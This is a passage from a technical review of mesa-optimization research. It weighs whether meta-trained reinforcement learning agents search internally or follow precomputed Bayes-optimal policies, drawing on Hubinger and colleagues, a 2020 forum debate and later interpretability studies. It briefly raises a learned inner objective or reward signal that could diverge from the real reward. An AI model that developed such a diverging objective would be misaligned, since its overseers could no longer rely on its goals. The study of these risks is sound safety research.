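The two-pull bandit doesn't satisfy this assumption, although it has infinitely many instances and the whole budget would go to search under the toy model. Even a player who knew $p$ would need only two policies: pull the unknown arm if $p$ is above 0.55, and otherwise the known arm. A player who doesn't know $p$ has to follow the same one of the six plans in every instance, because all the instances look the same before the first pull. Picking one plan out of six takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, for the entire family. In the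 worked example, setting $N = 1$ to reflect the single shared policy gives $x^* = 0.05$, which is practically no search.

Mazes fit the assumption better, since a new layout needs a new route. But an agent that found the target in the first episode could remember its path and repeat it without planning. The diversity argument seems strongest when an agent still has a lot to work out after identifying its task, as in a new chess position. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that $N$ is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels.

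### Short programs and fast programs

Training also tends to favour simple models, and a search procedure can be a compact way to represent a complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single long maze, where a general method for finding a path through any maze is shorter than a list of all the turns. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes from only one example.

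For a bandit game with two unknown arms and 100 pulls, a short planning program could replace the millions of lines in the table. But so could a short rule like UCB, which wins slightly less than perfect play and doesn't compare plans. A preference for short programs is therefore a reason to doubt that a network contains a huge table, but a much weaker reason to think that it plans.

A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, according to Hubinger and colleagues, because it favors heuristics worked out during training. They speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. In a later discussion, one researcher offered a counterexample in which the smallest circuit simulates an agent that searches. Demski then estimated that a circuit that runs a search needs about as many parts as the search has steps, while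 a circuit that stores every answer may grow exponentially with the length of the input. Storing the answers would therefore use fewer parts only if the search takes longer than exponential time.

Memory eases the time penalty on search, which favours search in recurrent agents as long as training can find it. Gradient descent makes small changes, most of which have to improve the score, but a search procedure may be useless until much of it is in place. In Duan and colleagues' experiment with a 50-armed bandit, training missed a better strategy that the network could represent.

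Ivan Vendrov, in *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, argues that the compression argument is wrong about what gradient descent selects for. A program's simplicity is usually measured by its length, which ignores how long it runs. Human programmers look for short programs because their time is expensive, and the shortest solution is often an explicit search. Deep learning instead fixes the amount of computation and optimizes the parameters to give the best approximate answer within that limit. His illustrative network has at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Search would use computation that could have gone into running a better policy directly, so Vendrov thinks such a network might well end up as a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

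To solve the long bandit game exactly, a planner has to work backwards from the last pull, one pull at a time, which takes about 100 serial steps. Just before the last pull there are 171,700 possible combinations of wins and losses, and even at one byte each their values would not fit into 100 kilobytes. A rule based on counts needs to store only four numbers. However, a recurrent agent runs a new round of computation at every pull, and it could also plan less exactly. Vendrov's argument is therefore good evidence against exhaustive planning in a single pass, but weaker evidence against a short or approximate search.

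He limits his argument to search, so gradient descent might still produce controllers that, like a thermostat, steer towards a represented outcome. He says it may also fail in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where there may be no shortcut more efficient than searching. He also notes that evolution, unlike current training methods, has to pass everything through a genome of limited size, which favours short descriptions. Humans are therefore a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce.

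Much of the disagreement that followed was about the word "search". Vendrov uses it to mean a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. He had quoted John Wentworth's claim that search is more compact, but Wentworth uses the word for any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Wentworth considers listing candidates and checking each one a very inefficient way to do this. People mostly solve hard problems by breaking them into parts and using abstractions and analogies, and he counts that as search. Vendrov calls it "not very search-like", since people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly. He also objects that Wentworth's definition would include methods that calculate the solution to a set of equations without trying any candidates.

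On Wentworth's definition, adaptation in a bandit is even weaker evidence of search. Even the planner in the two-pull game would not count as a general problem solver, because it solves only one kind of problem for one fixed objective. An exchange in *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* ended in agreement that search is a continuum, with listing and evaluating actions at one end and mapping inputs straight to actions at the other. On that view, Vendrov claims that gradient descent does not push programs far towards the searching end, which is compatible with networks checking a few options before acting.

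### Learning that must happen inside the network

Hubinger made a more direct argument in an online discussion in 2020. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from an episode only after the agent has acted. If acting well requires learning during the episode, the model must have some learning procedure of its own.

Another researcher objected that some training algorithms change the weights after every observation. He would still expect a recurrent agent trained this way on bandits to learn to adapt, so the timing of updates couldn't be the whole explanation. Hubinger answered that even these algorithms cannot use the result of an action until the agent has taken it. More generally, he argued that if every computationally feasible algorithm that comes close to the optimal policy has to perform a certain operation, the trained model must perform that operation itself, because training can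 adjust its response to a situation only after it has responded.

The objector accepted this but asked what the operation was. Learning normally means a lasting change, which affects only later steps, and by then a weight update could have made the same change. Within one step, "learning" might mean only that the policy depends on its observations. Hubinger replied that he had deliberately kept the word vague, and suggested an example of learning within a step: a language model that has to work out from a prompt what a person is trying to do. The objector agreed that this was learning in the everyday sense but did not see why it required a reinforcement learning algorithm inside the model.

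Applied to the two-pull game, Hubinger's argument is that the result of the first pull must decide the second, and the three-line table meets this requirement. The necessity argument is correct here, but it shows only that the network has a memory and uses it.

It also does not explain why an agent would store its results in its activations when training could, in principle, store them in the weights. The objector's explanation was that gradient descent is poorly suited to keeping track of a task. A bandit player needs a few statistics, such as the wins and losses on each arm. Activations can change to the right values immediately, but weights change in small steps that may not lead to those values. On this account, training produces adaptive agents because keeping a tally in memory is easy, and the agents do not search among policies.

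Demski had suggested two other reasons. If rewards are rare, the agent might develop its own reward signal to get faster feedback. Or it might learn to adjust its own learning rate, because the outer algorithm's rate is badly suited to the task. The agent's own reward signal would be more worrying, because it could diverge from the real reward, but Demski offered it only as a possibility. A commenter added that an inner procedure can be much faster than the algorithm that trained it because it is more specialized. Dactyl, a robot hand controlled by a recurrent network, adapts quickly to changes in the hand, but what it learned would not help it play a video game.

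### Four ordinary conditions

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post by Lee Sharkey for an AI safety company, argues that nearly all reinforcement learning meets the conditions for this kind of adaptation. Sharkey uses "RL²" for any agent that learns to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm in its activations, and names four conditions under which one can emerge:

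1. The agent's observations correlate with reward.
2. Its observations also correlate with its past actions.
3. It has a memory that persists through time.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

The first two conditions allow the agent to judge whether its actions have brought it closer to valuable states. Memory allows it to refine this judgement and its understanding of the current task over time. Variety among the tasks makes this useful, since in a single fixed task the agent could learn one sequence of actions instead.

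Most agents can see how their environment responds to them, and most games and robotics problems let them see something related to reward. Sharkey treats bandits as one of the less common exceptions, so the 2016 experiments fed the last action and reward directly to the network. Memory is standard in agents for partially observable problems. Even an agent without internal memory can sometimes use its surroundings as memory, though this is harder to learn. Sharkey also argues that a single maze counts as a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random positions or acts partly at random, because it then has to cope with many different situations. He admits this is a little pedantic.

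These conditions identify settings in which depending on history improves performance, but they don't guarantee an optimizer in the strict sense. A network trained on the two-pull game satisfies all four, yet it may play perfectly using the three-line table. If nearly every task is a distribution of tasks, calling an agent RL² does little to distinguish it from other trained agents. Sharkey writes that his argument blurs the line between RL² and an agent that merely adapts during a task.

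He also writes that RL² is "pretty much inevitable" in most interesting settings, but that the main concern is agents that have learned to search or plan, not RL² itself. He expects planning to emerge as these systems grow, for three reasons that he calls weak indications: some behavioural signs of planning in trained agents, an analogy with the human prefrontal cortex, and a theoretical argument about the Bayesian objective that such agents approximate. He finds the theoretical argument the most convincing.

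### The exchange of August 2020

The clearest debate over what adaptation shows began with an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick said that his group had trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks and was surprised to find that a second learning algorithm had appeared in the networks' activity. He said that this is bound to happen when a system has a memory, reinforcement learning shapes that memory, and the training tasks are related. Adam Scholl summarized the interview and a 2018 paper from the same group for an AI safety forum. Scholl called the result a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it.

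One experiment Scholl reported used a bandit whose payouts were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. With its weights frozen, the network adjusted faster to new results in the volatile periods, much as people do. This is more impressive than switching after a loss, but a rule that takes bigger steps after a run of surprising results would do something similar.

Nevan Wichers responded that the network could be using a very simple heuristic. In an experiment where the agent chooses between two images, it could pick the one that brought the most reward in the last ten steps 90% of the time, and choose at random otherwise. Such a policy adapts without considering possible actions and evaluating them with a utility function. If one image gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, an agent with no information gets an average reward of 0.5 per choice. Once the heuristic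 has settled on the better image, the average rises to $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$. Another commenter replied that the researchers had evidence of a more sophisticated strategy, in which the networks track the statistics an ideal player would need. But he described this as *amortized* inference, which is the alternative to internal search.

Rohin Shah was blunter, calling the experiment "~zero evidence" that the weights encode a search algorithm. He regarded it as basic theory that a good policy for a partially observable problem has to depend on the history. To him, an agent that explores a bandit and then settles on the best arm was no different in kind from a Pong player that looks at where the ball is before moving the paddle. He argued that everyone should already expect reinforcement learning to find roughly optimal policies, and optimal policies for bandits use past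 rewards, so the experiment shouldn't change anyone's mind. He didn't object to saying that the network had learned a learning algorithm, only to treating this as news.

Probabilities make the point clearer. Suppose that someone gives a network trained on the two-pull game a 10% chance of being a planner and a 90% chance of being a table, and then watches it play perfectly. A planner would certainly do this, and so would a table, so the chance that it is a planner is still 10%. The result would be different if the alternatives to planning had trouble with the task. If a planner had an 80% chance of reaching some score on a harder task and a network without search only a 20% chance, then reaching it would raise the probability of a planner to

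$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31.$$

Good adaptation can be evidence of search, but only on tasks where an agent that doesn't search would probably do worse, which excludes small bandit problems.

Scholl replied that the researchers had experience in machine learning and still seemed to find the result surprising. Shah conceded that this counted against his claim that the result would be obvious to experts, but noted that Duan and colleagues had reported similar results without calling them surprising. Scholl also cited the two-step task, an experiment that Wang and colleagues had designed to distinguish look-ahead planning from simpler learning. They took the results to favour planning. This is a better kind of evidence than adaptation alone, because the two mechanisms would produce different behaviour in the task.

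He also found it hard to imagine how an agent could reliably find its way out of a maze without doing something one could reasonably call searching for the exit. Moving through a maze to find the exit is searching in the ordinary sense, but the strict definition requires an internal search among possible actions or plans. Someone in a dark room can find the door by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing any routes.

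Scholl's last argument was that if the human prefrontal cortex is the same kind of system as meta-RL agents, and it searches, then larger agents may come to search even if existing ones do not. This makes the result relevant to forecasts about future systems, but only for someone who accepts both claims about the brain.

Scholl joked that he was becoming a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search almost everywhere. Shah replied that, on such a broad view, any generally intelligent policy produced by reinforcement learning would be a mesa-optimizer by definition, since intelligence includes the ability to learn quickly. The probability of mesa-optimization in such systems would then be close to 1 before anyone ran an experiment. But calling a system a mesa-optimizer in this broad sense would no longer imply that it represents an objective that could be wrong.

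Hubinger agreed with Shah about the evidence. He said the result was not new and wasn't evidence about the models' internal structure, so it wasn't really evidence about mesa-optimization. Scholl asked how this fitted with the 2019 paper, which had called research of this kind the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are consistent, because training on many tasks, with memory, may be the set-up most likely to produce a mesa-optimizer even though the resulting agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it is one.

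### From general competence to a world model

An agent that could pursue many different goals over many steps would be doing more than adapting within one family of tasks. It would seem to need a model of its environment, which it could use to plan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that such an agent needs a model. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the full state, that each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. The goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, where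 $\delta$ is its failure rate.

The theorem states that anyone who can question such an agent can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses choices that work like bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to learn from such an agent how often the known arm pays. She gives the agent a goal that it can achieve either by pressing a left button and then winning at most $k$ of the next 100 pulls, or by pressing a right button and then winning more than $k$. A perfect agent presses right when $k$ is small and left when $k$ is large. If the arm pays with probability 0.55, the agent switches at $k = 55$, so the experimenter can estimate the probability as 0.55 without looking inside the network.

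For $P = 0.55$, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent is perfect at goals of depth 101, and at most about 0.03 if it achieves half the best possible success rate at goals of depth 1,001. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals. They also proved that the result does not extend to agents that only have to bring about immediate outcomes. Such an agent's policy can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so they cannot be inferred from it.

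Meta-RL agents differ from these agents in two respects. The first is that they do not see the whole state, because nobody tells them which task they are in. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to such environments and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. As he discusses, the extension holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals referred to the agent's observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

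The second difference is that many meta-RL agents have only one goal, to collect reward, so an experimenter can test them in far fewer ways. The best policy in the two-pull game is the same for every known payout between 1/3 and 5/9, so someone who observed perfect play could conclude only that the payout lies in this range.

An agent can have an accurate world model without performing search. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" is still ambiguous and covers learned simulators and video generators as well as models that predict what an action will do. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of approximate transition probabilities. These predict what would follow from an action, but search also needs a process that proposes actions and judges the outcomes. The belief tracker in the bandit has such a model but doesn't search.

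The theorem concerns information that an outsider can recover from the agent's choices. An outsider could also recover the figure of 0.55 from a large table that listed the right button for every value of $k$, though the table would compute nothing. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

General competence still makes search more plausible. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no network could store an answer to each. An agent that could handle all of them would have to calculate something when it received a new goal. If it estimated its chances under each alternative and took the better one, it would be evaluating options at run time, as the strict definition requires. But it might instead have learned a formula that gives the answer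 directly.

No real agent is likely to be that general. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generically cannot be competent at every goal when the world is much larger than the agent. It replaces the general guarantee with a local one, in which good performance on a small set of goals certifies the agent's model for only some transitions. For the other transitions, an observer who sees the agent fail cannot tell whether its model or its planning was wrong.

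## Whether a precomputed policy explains the same behaviour

The main alternative to run-time search is an amortized policy that covers a whole family of tasks. During training, the network would have learned a good action for every state of knowledge the agent can reach, so afterwards it would only have to track which state the agent is in. This account is mathematically exact, so researchers can compare trained networks with it on problems small enough to solve.

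### One problem made from many tasks

Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, combine all the tasks into one problem by making the task part of the hidden state. The full state is the pair $(x,w)$, where $x$ is what the agent sees and $w$ is the task. The task is drawn from the distribution $p(w)$ at the start and stays the same until the end.

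The agent never sees $w$, but its history $h_t$ contains evidence about it. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(w \mid h_t) \propto p(w)\,p(x_0 \mid w)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} P(r_k, x_{k+1} \mid x_k, a_k, w).$$

The posterior is the probability of each task given the history. It is calculated by multiplying how common the task is by how well the task predicts each thing the agent has seen, including the rewards. An agent that doesn't know the task reveals nothing about it through its choices, so only the outcomes count as evidence, and the agent's policy does not appear in the formula.

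The posterior and the visible state $x_t$ together make up the belief state, which is all an optimal agent needs to know about its past. If two histories lead to the same belief state, each possible future has the same probability after both, whatever the agent does, so the best way to continue is also the same.

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected return given the task distribution and the history so far. It explores whenever the expected extra reward from a more informative belief state outweighs the reward lost by exploring.

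### How much the belief state saves

Consider a bandit with two unknown arms. Every pull has four possible results, since the agent can pull either arm and can win or lose. Ten pulls can therefore go in $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ different ways. But each arm's chance of paying stays fixed, so the order of the results is irrelevant. Only the wins and losses on each arm matter, which are four numbers that add up to ten, and there are just

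$$\binom{13}{3} = 286$$

such sets of counts. Storing the full history takes 20 bits, while storing the counts takes a little over 8. After 20 pulls there are more than a trillion histories but only 1,771 sets of counts.

With so few cases, someone can work out the best action for each of them before the game begins. Let $V_n(b)$ be the most that an agent can expect to win with $n$ pulls left and belief state $b$. Then

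$$V_n(b) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r + V_{n-1}(b') \mid b, a\right], \qquad V_0(b) = 0,$$

where $b'$ is the belief state after the result of the next pull. The calculation starts from the last pull and works backwards. In the two-pull game, it gives the same answer as comparing all six plans. Once the best action for each belief state is on paper, the values can go in the bin. For the ten-pull game, the finished table has 715 lines, one for every set of counts that can come before a pull.

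In his 2002 doctoral thesis on optimal learning, Michael Duff described this kind of procedure as "an offline computation of an online, adaptive machine". A participant in the 2020 exchange about Botvinick's networks quoted this description. Duff compared the procedure to compiling a learning strategy, which the designer can then load into an agent. The strategy responds to every new result, but all the optimization happens before loading.

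Meta-RL training adjusts a network's weights until the network scores well, rather than working backwards through a table of beliefs. On the amortized account, training still produces a similar result, a memory that tracks the belief state and a fixed mapping from that memory to an action.

### What training pushes a policy towards

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive this for agents with memory. Their simplest derivation for agents that act concerns imitation. Each training task has an expert who knows what the task is. The network receives only the history $h$ and predicts the expert's action. If it gives probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ to the expert's action $a$, its penalty is $-\log \pi(a \mid h)$.

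Many different tasks can produce the same history. Averaged over those tasks, the penalty at $h$ is

$$L = -\sum_w P(w \mid h) \sum_a P(a \mid w, h)\,\log \pi(a \mid h).$$

The network can't see $w$, so $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the same for every task in the sum. The two sums can therefore change places:

$$L = -\sum_a M(a \mid h)\,\log \pi(a \mid h), \qquad M(a \mid h) = \sum_w P(a \mid w, h)\,P(w \mid h).$$

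This is the cross-entropy between $M$ and $\pi$, which is lowest when the two are equal. Training therefore pushes the policy towards $M$.

In the formula for $M$, $P(w \mid h)$ is the probability that the current task is $w$, given the history. $P(a \mid w, h)$ is the probability that an expert who knew the task was $w$ would take action $a$. The sum averages the experts' action probabilities, weighting each expert by the probability of their task given the history.

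The network doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule to learn this. If a third of the times $h$ comes up in training belong to one task, that task's expert supplies a third of the penalties at $h$. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule". In their procedure, the network's policy chooses the actions during training and the expert only supplies the penalties. If the expert chose the actions, the history would contain hints about the task that the network would not have when acting alone.

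In the two-pull game, an expert who knows $p$ pulls the unknown arm if $p$ is above 0.55. The chance of this is 45% at the start, so a perfectly trained imitator pulls the unknown arm first 45% of the time. After a win on that arm, it pulls it again with probability $1 - 0.55^2$, or about 70%, and after a loss with probability $0.45^2$, or about 20%. This is the same as Thompson sampling, which does badly in such a short game. It wins 1.074 on average, less than the 1.10 from pulling the known arm twice.

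The mixture therefore doesn't describe the agents of 2016, which learned from reward. Ortega and colleagues treat such agents separately, as learning the expected future reward of each action. The posterior then weights values instead of choices:

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_w P(w \mid h)\,Q_w(h,a),$$

where $Q_w(h,a)$ is the reward to expect if the task is $w$ and the agent takes $a$ and then continues with its policy. The Bayes-optimal agent takes the action with the highest average value, which in the two-pull game means always starting with the unknown arm.

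The difference is largest when an agent must give up immediate reward to get valuable information. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, use a bandit in which one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm, the oracle, gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the arm that gives 5. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the oracle first. An expert who already knows the right arm never pulls it, so an agent that copied such experts perfectly would never pull it either.

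### Two readings of the formula

Sharkey's post for Conjecture argues from the mixture that large meta-RL agents will learn to plan. There are usually far too many possible tasks to sum over one by one, and perhaps the easiest way to approximate the sum is to average a few samples. An agent that did this would pick a handful of worlds that are likely given its history and work out the best action in each, probably by predicting the consequences of different actions. It would then choose the action that works best across the sample. These steps look a lot like planning, and the agent would be evaluating options at run time.

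Sharkey applies the formula to RL² agents in general, although Ortega and colleagues derive it for imitators. His last step, choosing what works best on average, belongs to the version for reward. This doesn't weaken his argument much, because that version also averages over possible worlds and ends by comparing values.

On the other reading, the network learns the value of the whole sum as a function of the history. After the imitator in the two-pull game wins on the unknown arm, a sampler might draw ten values of $p$ from its belief, find that about seven are above 0.55, and so pull the unknown arm with probability 0.7. A network that has fitted the sum outputs 0.7 after a win and 0.2 after a loss, without evaluating any particular value of $p$. Sharkey concedes that agents might learn something like this, with heuristics that approximate the whole integral in parallel.

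*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adopts the one-pass reading for transformers that learn from examples in their input. It holds that such a network approximates the Bayesian prediction directly in its forward pass, without explicitly running gradient descent on its parameters at test time. But the supporting mathematics describes what an ideal network with unlimited capacity and training data would output. A network could produce the same output by sampling, so the one-pass reading is only one interpretation of the result.

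The sum also contains two problems, inferring the task, $P(w \mid h)$, and choosing an action given the task, $P(a \mid w, h)$. A network could solve each in a different way. In a bandit the second problem is trivial, because an agent that knows the payouts just pulls the better arm. In a maze it can be the harder problem. Sharkey's reading therefore seems weakest for bandits, where a simple function of four counts gives the answer, and more plausible for tasks that remain difficult after the agent has identified them.

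### What researchers found in trained networks

The evidence that trained networks keep something like a belief state mostly dates from 2019 to 2022. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network of 20 LSTM cells (a common type of memory unit) to predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, in sequences of ten. An ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, so its possible states form a triangular grid in which heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same point. When they plotted the network's memory along its two main directions of variation, the plot closely resembled this grid.

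Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this resemblance in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution, and trained ten LSTM networks on each task in episodes of 20 steps. The networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents. For the bandits, this means they collected nearly the same reward, a sensible measure because several policies can be equally good. In an illustration with three episodes, networks trained on 20 steps still performed well over 30.

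To compare the insides, Mikulik and colleagues used the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second corresponds to a state of the first, in such a way that the same inputs lead to corresponding states and the same outputs. If each simulates the other, the two count as computationally equivalent. Real networks never match exactly, so the group did the following:

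1. They gave the trained network and the optimal agent the same sequence of inputs and recorded the internal states of both.
2. They trained a separate network to translate the states of one into the states of the other.
3. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the outputs changed when they used the translated states instead.
4. They repeated this in the opposite direction.

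Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent worked very well for both states and outputs, but translation worked less well in the other direction, with noticeable errors in the outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts of heads and tails, so they give the optimal agent the same state, but they may leave a network in two different states. In that case, no translation from counts to network states can be right for both sequences. Training does not reward a network for merging the two states.

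In a control experiment on the bandits, even untrained networks often had states that translated well into belief states. A large random recurrent network tends to give each history a distinct state, from which a good translator can recover the counts. The good match in states is therefore weak evidence that training produced a belief state. The match in outputs is better evidence, because it shows that the belief state recovered from a trained network is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour.

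Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, treat the recurrent memory of such an agent as a state estimator, which updates a belief about the task, and the output layer as a policy over beliefs. To test this, they built a second agent that couldn't learn within a trial. They erased its memory after every episode but told it which task it was in from the second episode on. If the ordinary agent's memory carries only a belief about the task, the two agents should behave alike.

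The two agents behaved alike in both environments. In one, there were ten pulls, and one of two arms always paid while the other never did. Both agents pulled an arm at random and then chose the paying arm on every later pull, for an average reward of 9.5. In the other environment, the goal was at one end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second, averaging 15.5 steps to the goal.

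The experiment shows that an agent can behave this way without a learning algorithm, but it is weaker evidence about what the ordinary agent does. Both agents played about as well as possible, and any two agents that do so will get about the same score, however they work. The tasks were also simple enough that one pull, or one visit to the end of the corridor, removed all doubt, leaving no intermediate beliefs to track.

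Alver and Precup also use their account to explain some failures that others had reported. For example, an RL² agent that had learned to move a simulated ant robot forwards could not make it move backwards. They say this is expected because moving backwards was never among the tasks the agent could infer it was in. This failure counts against the idea that such agents contain a general-purpose learning algorithm, but not against planning, because a planner with a fixed list of possible tasks would fail in the same way.

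Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five kinds of recurrent network to predict the return of each action in tasks other than bandits. They used mutual information to measure, in bits, how much a network's hidden state reveals about the correct belief. One task was a T-shaped maze with a corridor of length 50, where a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the far end. Specifying the agent's position and the sign takes at most 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 achieved the maximum return.

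Return and mutual information rose together in this maze, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was weaker in a task where the agent climbs a mountain using noisy readings of its altitude (0.59, or 0.30 when comparing ranks). Both quantities increase during training, so some correlation would appear in any case. In a more informative experiment, the group added variables that the agent could partly observe but that had no effect on reward. During training, the hidden states came to contain less information about these variables and more about the useful ones. One would expect this of a network that keeps the information its policy needs, whether it then looks up an action or plans one.

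### How exact the match is

More recent work confirms that these networks often behave almost optimally, but also shows that their memories are not neat belief states. Kuo and colleagues repeated the simulation test on a wider set of tasks, including bandits whose payouts change over time and the "Tiger" problem, in which an agent has to open one of two doors. One door hides a treasure, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, but what it hears is unreliable.

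The standard RL² agent came close to the best possible return on most tasks. As in the earlier study, its recurrent memory was not equivalent to the minimal belief state. It failed on the hardest version of Tiger, where the tiger moves and listening is least reliable, and on the oracle bandit, where it learned to pull the oracle first but didn't use the answer consistently. These results suggest that representing the belief and using it well are separate abilities.

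The group also built an agent in which one module learns to predict the next observation and reward, and passes a compact summary of the history to a second module that chooses the action. This agent came close to the best return on every task, and its summaries matched the Bayes-optimal belief states much better. The second module is a feedforward network without memory, so it must map beliefs to actions in a single pass. This is the best evidence here that a precomputed mapping can be enough for near-optimal play, although a single pass through several layers might still contain a brief comparison of options. The results also don't show that an RL² agent, which learns everything from reward, separates tracking beliefs from choosing actions in the same way.

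Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers instead of recurrent networks. Their main model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to imitate an expert who knows the task by predicting the best arm from a history of pulls. A perfectly trained version would therefore do Thompson sampling, and its choices should depend only on each arm's number of pulls and total reward.

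To test this, they sorted the results in a history from lowest to highest reward, which changes the order but not the totals. Such a test can detect a learner whose estimates depend on order, like the value learner from the two-pull game. After one win and one loss on the unknown arm, the belief tracker's estimate is 0.5 whichever came first. The value learner's score is 0.49 if the win came first and 0.60 if the loss did. With the known arm at 0.55, the value learner would switch to the known arm in the first case and stay with the unknown arm in the second.

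The transformer failed every test, on histories of 50 to 500 pulls in ordinary bandits and 25 to 200 in bandits whose arms share an unknown parameter. Each test used 5,000 bandits. In every test where arms simply win or lose, a model that passes on average would have had a chance below $10^{-79}$ of showing so large a discrepancy. The discrepancy is therefore systematic, but with samples of this size it could still be small. After the group redesigned the network to ignore order, its output still changed when they replaced individual rewards with others that had the same total, so sensitivity to order isn't the whole explanation.

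A second test checks whether the probability of choosing an arm stays the same on average after a pull, as it does under Thompson sampling. In the two-pull game, a Thompson sampler first pulls the unknown arm with probability 0.45. If it tries that arm, the probability becomes 0.6975 after a win and 0.2025 after a loss, which average 0.45. Chen and colleagues trained two variants of their model that also predict rewards, and let them generate their own continuations. The first variant failed this test in every setting and the second in all but two. Yet in bandits with normally distributed rewards, the second variant lost almost exactly as much to bad pulls as Thompson sampling did, so similar performance is poor evidence that a model works like a Bayesian agent.

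Failing the second test doesn't rule out Bayes-optimal play. The best player of the two-pull game always starts with the unknown arm and then pulls it again only half the time, so its average changes too. The first test is more general, because a Bayes-optimal player of these bandits also doesn't need to know the order of the results. But failing it isn't evidence of search, because a crude rule that gives too much weight to recent results would also fail, and training could have fixed that rule in advance. These results weaken the claim that the precomputed policy is exactly Bayesian more than the claim that it is precomputed.

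### From belief to action

Even a perfect match with a Bayes-optimal agent would leave the main question open. The simulation test compares two machines' outputs and their memories between steps, but it doesn't examine how each machine gets from its memory to its output within a step. The planner and the table in the two-pull game would therefore count as computationally equivalent, although only the planner searches.

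Mikulik and colleagues compared their networks with an optimal bandit player that used Gittins indices they had calculated beforehand. A player that recalculated the indices at every pull would have had the same states and made the same choices, so the networks would have matched it equally well. The result therefore supports the amortized account's claim that the memory tracks a belief, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim that the action comes from a fixed mapping.

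An agent can both track a belief and search. *VariBASed* (2026) describes an agent designed to do both. A neural network learns to approximate the belief, because exact beliefs are usually intractable, and the agent uses Monte Carlo planning. Finding the best policy over all possible beliefs is also intractable for most interesting problems, so engineers have a reason to leave some of the work until run time. Training might produce the same division of work for the same reason.

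It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger tasks. Mikulik and colleagues had to choose tasks with known solutions, and they warn that in more complex cases the network may be unable to implement the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it. Ortega and colleagues likewise describe the assumption that training finds the best solution as very strong. They add that the number of situations a network has to distinguish depends on how many histories are interchangeable. If none are, that number grows exponentially with the length of the task.

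Bandits suit a precomputed policy unusually well, since a million histories reduce to 286 cases. A maze on a grid of 100 squares, each either open or a wall, has about $10^{30}$ possible layouts, and most of them need their own routes. An agent that has fully explored such a maze has a perfect belief state, but this belief is only a map. The agent still has to work out a route from it, either by a rule learned in training or by searching.

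## What behavioural tests can and cannot show

Further testing on tasks that an agent already plays perfectly can't show whether it is planning or following a precomputed policy. A useful behavioural test puts the agent in a situation where the two would lead it to act differently. Such a test is hard to design because a precomputed policy can be anything from a three-line table to a flexible rule that responds to many features of a task. A test that excludes the table may not exclude the flexible rule.

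### The two-step task

Neuroscientists developed the two-step task to find out whether people and animals plan ahead or just repeat actions that were rewarded. They call planning with a model of the environment "model-based" control, and acting on stored values "model-free" control. In the version that Wang and colleagues gave their network in 2016, the agent first chooses between two actions, which I will call left and right.

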